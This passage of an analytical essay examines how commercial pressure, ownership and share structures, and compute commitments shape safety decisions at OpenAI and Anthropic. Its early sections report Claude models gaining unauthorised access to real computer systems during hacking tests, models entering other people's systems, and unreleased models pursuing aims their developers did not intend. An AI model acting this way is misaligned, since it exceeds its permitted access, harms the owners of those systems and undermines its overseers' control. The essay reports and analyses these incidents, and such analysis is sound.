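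OpenAI's past is some evidence against this argument. *OpenAI paces the frontier*, a newsletter article, notes that the company held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and delayed GPT-4 by seven months for alignment testing. No failure prompted either decision, and OpenAI had far less money then. The GPT-4 delay was also several times as long as the hold on its largest run. However, the earlier delays affected only releases, whereas the hold came with OpenAI's first announced limits on internal use and further training, which probably cost more per week. OpenAI also had weaker competitors when it delayed GPT-4, so the contrast supports the rivalry view at least as well as the idea that success made the company careless.

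Rivalry doesn't explain why OpenAI paused training in August while its main competitor was saying that it had no need to. OpenAI may have paused partly to keep its own staff from leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior people who had recently left, including the head of safety systems, and quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. There was also some commercial benefit. Dotan and colleagues note that alarm about AI hacking helps sell cyber-defence tools, which OpenAI was promoting when it launched Astra. This benefit could explain why OpenAI publicised Astra's abilities, but it hardly explains why the company gave up weeks of training.

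OpenAI may also have been responding to future dangers. Sam Altman told Heath that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued aims their developers had not intended. Mowshowitz thinks this, more than the breach itself, was perhaps the main reason OpenAI reacted so forcefully. If so, the halt was partly preventive. But the breach had also shown OpenAI what a misaligned model could do, so the two motives are hard to separate.

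### Anthropic's case for not pausing

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its halt, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. According to Axios, it argued that these safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. Anthropic was also heavily using an unreleased model inside the company. This model was stronger than its best product in many internal tasks, but Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

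The argument is reasonable in principle, because a pause only buys time for safeguards, and a company that already has good ones gains little from it. But it depends on how well the company knows its own safeguards, and Anthropic had recent reason for doubt. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, and an outside company's test environment had given them internet access by mistake.

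Mills and Sabin (2026) reported at the end of August, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that Anthropic had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, which they could leave only after meeting set security goals. Anthropic said the training pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. The August statement was about whether more capable models required a pause, so it doesn't strictly contradict any of this, but a reader on 14 August would have thought Anthropic had seen no reason to stop anything.

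In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. Both companies discovered a gap in their tests in the same summer, and both filled it after their models had entered other people's systems. One company was losing money and the other had just reported an operating profit, which suggests that profit made little difference to whether the tests were added before or after the failure.

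The best example of a lab acting first came in November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had happened. The July incidents didn't trigger the decision, but they were only four months old and may have influenced it. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz argues that even Anthropic had been doing less for safety than its own business interests over the next 3 to 12 months would justify. He expects both labs to take near-term alignment work more seriously for a while, but doubts that they will also invest in well-chosen long-term research. Part of the November delay's purpose, protecting the model's weights, did go beyond repairing the summer's failures.

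## Whether ownership and a stock listing change the incentive

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, 11 days before it announced that delay. Its new shareholders couldn't have prevented the delay, because the founders and an independent trust hold nearly all the control. OpenAI has a charitable foundation above it for a similar reason. These arrangements protect work on anticipating failure fairly well from impatient investors. They protect it less well from managers made overconfident by success, or from payments a lab has already committed to.

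### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation obliges its directors to consider the public, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. The company therefore added what Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in it. The trust has a share class of its own, one of five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains most of the rules:

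| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
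| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders win any general vote on which they agree, even if every other shareholder opposes them. If most of them can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the public's, so the public decides.

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the general vote fills the other three, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, so the trust's directors can outvote the rest if they all agree. But in early October one of the trust's seats was empty, and the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. As chief executive, Amodei could have won a 3–3 vote against every director the trust had chosen.

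Others can also overrule the trust. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, in June, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust and remove its directors. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The main check on the trust seems to have moved from investors to the founders and employees.

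The employees' shares are meant to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that an employee who goes to work for a rival loses them. A safety researcher who left for another lab in protest would therefore lose this vote, while colleagues who saw no problem would keep theirs.

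The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at Anthropic. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make the directors slower to replace. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

Until then, much depends on the founders' motives. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At that price, each would give about $16 billion to charity and keep about $4 billion. The pledge changes who gets most of the money, but the founders still have a reason to want a high share price.

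The founders' votes let them accept lower profits for safety without losing their jobs. But Levinthal and March worried that success would make managers underestimate danger, and such a mistake is harder to correct when nobody can outvote the founders. Only the trust has both the independence and the power to challenge them.

### Whether the trust could challenge the founders

Mowshowitz doubts the trust is suited to this. He writes that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October its four members were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

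Trustees may not need to be specialists, because they choose directors rather than run experiments. Bernanke dealt with the 2008 financial crisis, a rare catastrophe, and Fontaine and Stubbs both know about threats to national security. Trustees could also seek expert advice, since an agreement with the company gives them access to its information and resources, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

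But the trustees would first need to suspect that something was wrong. Nokia's executives had all the authority they needed and still couldn't tell how far behind their software was. Trustees who can't assess a test for hidden goals depend in the same way on what the staff tell them. The board's safety and risk committee has the same weakness. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan does have more relevant experience than most directors, because his industry has to test its products before selling them.

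A trust can also have formal powers that it can't use. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that the Trust's purpose is to act against people with enormous financial incentives, which is hard even if nobody set out to weaken the Trust.

Suppose the trust could try to block a dangerous release. Blocking it would prevent 10 units of expected harm, and keeping the trust in place would prevent 30 more in future. If the founders and employees would respond by overruling and abolishing the trust with probability *q*, trying to block the release would prevent 10 × (1 − *q*) units of harm on average but lose 30 × *q* units of future prevention. The trust should act only if *q* is below 25%. As the company becomes more valuable, a delay costs it more money and its employees' shares are worth more, so *q* probably rises with success. The trust could then become less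 willing to intervene as the company grew, even if its rules stayed the same.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's managers and investors have less formal power over the people who oversee the company than Anthropic's do. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions about safety, according to Gioino. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the company's directors will consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, in which the trust elects a bare majority of the board and directors have to balance several interests.

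The foundation's directors are less independent, though. Gioino reports that nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. A director who approved a product launch on the company's board may be reluctant to block it on the foundation's. The foundation also received about 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured, so its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's valuation, whereas Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits. A larger endowment lets the foundation do more good, which gives even a conscientious director a reason to favour growth.

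Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than OpenAI's old board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023. Fried says that Altman selected the current board. He and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, argue that guardians who can override investors can harm both the investors and the cause they serve. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end the Israeli licensee's right to sell the ice cream. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it in Israel.

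In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then reinstated him after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors who were most concerned about safety lost their seats. A board could have controlled a small nonprofit with no product much more easily. OpenAI's commercial success had given employees valuable shares and an offer of jobs at Microsoft, which weakened the board without changing its legal powers.

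Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because the threat of removal, as it stood in June, should stop the trust from going too far. His reasoning is convincing if the main danger is a reckless trust, but the same threat would also discourage a trust from acting on a real danger that nobody else could see. He also acknowledges that no one has tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure. With only three companies to study, two of which have had a public crisis, it is too early to say that such structures always fail.

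OpenAI could also change its rules. If the rules made it hard to list its shares at a good price, Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### Promises to buy computing power

Suppliers can influence a lab without holding votes. Anthropic must meet its $895 billion in spending commitments whoever controls the board. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

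Anthropic can pay next year's bills, because it had $146.6 billion available in September and expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. But together these sums cover less than a third of its total bills. Paying the rest would take more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, even if running the company cost nothing else. Anthropic therefore needs either much higher sales or more money from investors, who will also expect growth.

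Some of the contracts explicitly link funding to revenue. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. After Google bought shares in November, $10 billion of its conditional financing remained. A lab that moved computing power from customers to safety research might miss a target and lose some of this money. Anthropic has kept the targets secret, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing them.

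Anthropic can also postpone some of its rent for chips by giving the chip company Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $10 billion for five years, it would owe about $15.6 billion at 9% (10 × 1.0225²⁰) or about $19 billion at 13%. Borrowing this way would ease the pressure for revenue now but increase it later.

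Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. If one did, the founders' share would give no protection, because it controls shareholder votes, not contracts. Workplace safety declined at companies that broke their loan conditions, which is a reason to worry that pressure from suppliers could weaken safety at Anthropic too.

Once a lab has committed to paying for chips, using them for safety research costs only what they would otherwise have earned. Suppose a lab must pay for 100 units of computing power regardless of demand. If customers want only 70, the lab can give the other 30 to safety researchers for little more than the cost of electricity. If customers want 110, every unit used for safety research is one the lab could have sold. So for a lab with large commitments, safety research costs least when demand falls short. But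 a lab in that position also struggles to pay its bills, and its managers may prefer to cut prices until customers use the spare chips.

Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter, so it was closer to the second case. But it orders capacity long before it expects to use it, so it could end up in the first case if it overestimates demand.

Expanding safety research would take little money compared with the commitments. If the July 2026 measurement was typical, Anthropic was using roughly $0.8–1.6 billion of computing power a year for safety research. Doubling that would take between 1% and 2.5% of the $70.7 billion. The commitments may explain why managers worry about every sale, but they don't make a larger safety effort unaffordable.

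### What happens to research after companies list

A stock listing could add another pressure, because shareholders who can sell at any time may care more about the next quarter than the next decade. Economists have studied how listing affects innovation, which differs from anticipating failure but also has distant and uncertain returns.

Comparing companies before and after they list would be misleading, because they often list just after a breakthrough, when their research would have become less original anyway. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) instead compared American companies that completed a listing with others that applied to list but withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the stock market falls in the weeks after they apply, which has nothing to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein therefore used movements of the Nasdaq index in the two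 months after each application to separate the effect of listing from companies' reasons for listing.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of applicants go on to list when the market rises and 75% when it falls, and that the later patents of the first group are 6% less influential on average. If the market affected patents only by changing who listed, the 6% gap must come from the 15% of applicants that listed only because the market rose. Listing must therefore have made their patents 40% less influential on average (0.06 ÷ 0.15).

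Bernstein estimated that going public reduced the influence of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40%. He found no clear change in the number of patents. Skilled inventors left after the listing, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The listed companies replaced part of this loss by hiring new inventors and buying more technology from other firms.

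Using March's distinction between exploration and exploitation, Gao, Hsu and Li (2018) found in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* that listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge than private companies' patents did, and less often entered new areas of technology. The main reason seemed to be that listed companies plan over shorter periods. If foresight is a form of exploration, this suggests that a listed lab would keep testing for known dangers but do less to look for new ones.

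Listing can also help research by raising money for it. Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, found that in industries that depend on outside money, listed companies produced more patents than private ones, and their patents were better and more original. In other industries, listed companies had no clear advantage. AI development depends heavily on outside money, so Anthropic may become more innovative after listing. But capability research would probably benefit first, and none of these studies shows whether the money would reach work that produces no patents or sales.

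Bernstein's finding about departures may matter more to a lab's ability to anticipate failure than his finding about patents. Once employees can sell their shares, those who worry most about the lab's direction can afford to leave, and March's simulation suggests that the remaining staff would correct fewer of the lab's mistakes. Wealth might also make the people who stay more willing to object, as it did for a few managers at Nokia.

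### Why founder control weakens the comparison

Shareholders could eventually replace the managers of most companies in these studies. Bernstein found that innovation suffered less where managers were harder to remove, and Anthropic's founders are about as hard to remove as managers can be. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Bernstein's 40% figure therefore probably overstates the harm to expect at Anthropic.

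Share price data suggest that investors can do well under founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to Lichtenberg. But investors accept weak voting rights most readily from companies they already expect to do well, so the share structure may not have caused the difference. Share returns also don't measure whether a company takes precautions.

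Founder control also does not prevent a low share price from hurting the company. Anthropic pays employees partly in shares and may need to sell more shares to meet its commitments. A fall in the price would make both more expensive.

Control also protects whatever its holder wants to do. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and their labs had the two lowest scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic's founders may care more about safety than either of them, but that would be because of their beliefs, and their votes only allow them to act on those beliefs. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, Anthropic calls its structure "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence", in a phrase that goes on to mention safety and responsibility but doesn't commit the company to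 spending any particular amount on either.

Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's first delay after listing. The shares reached a record three days after Amodei announced it. But a six-week delay may be too short to reduce sales much, and other news could have raised the price. A delay long enough to make Anthropic miss a revenue target would be a better test.
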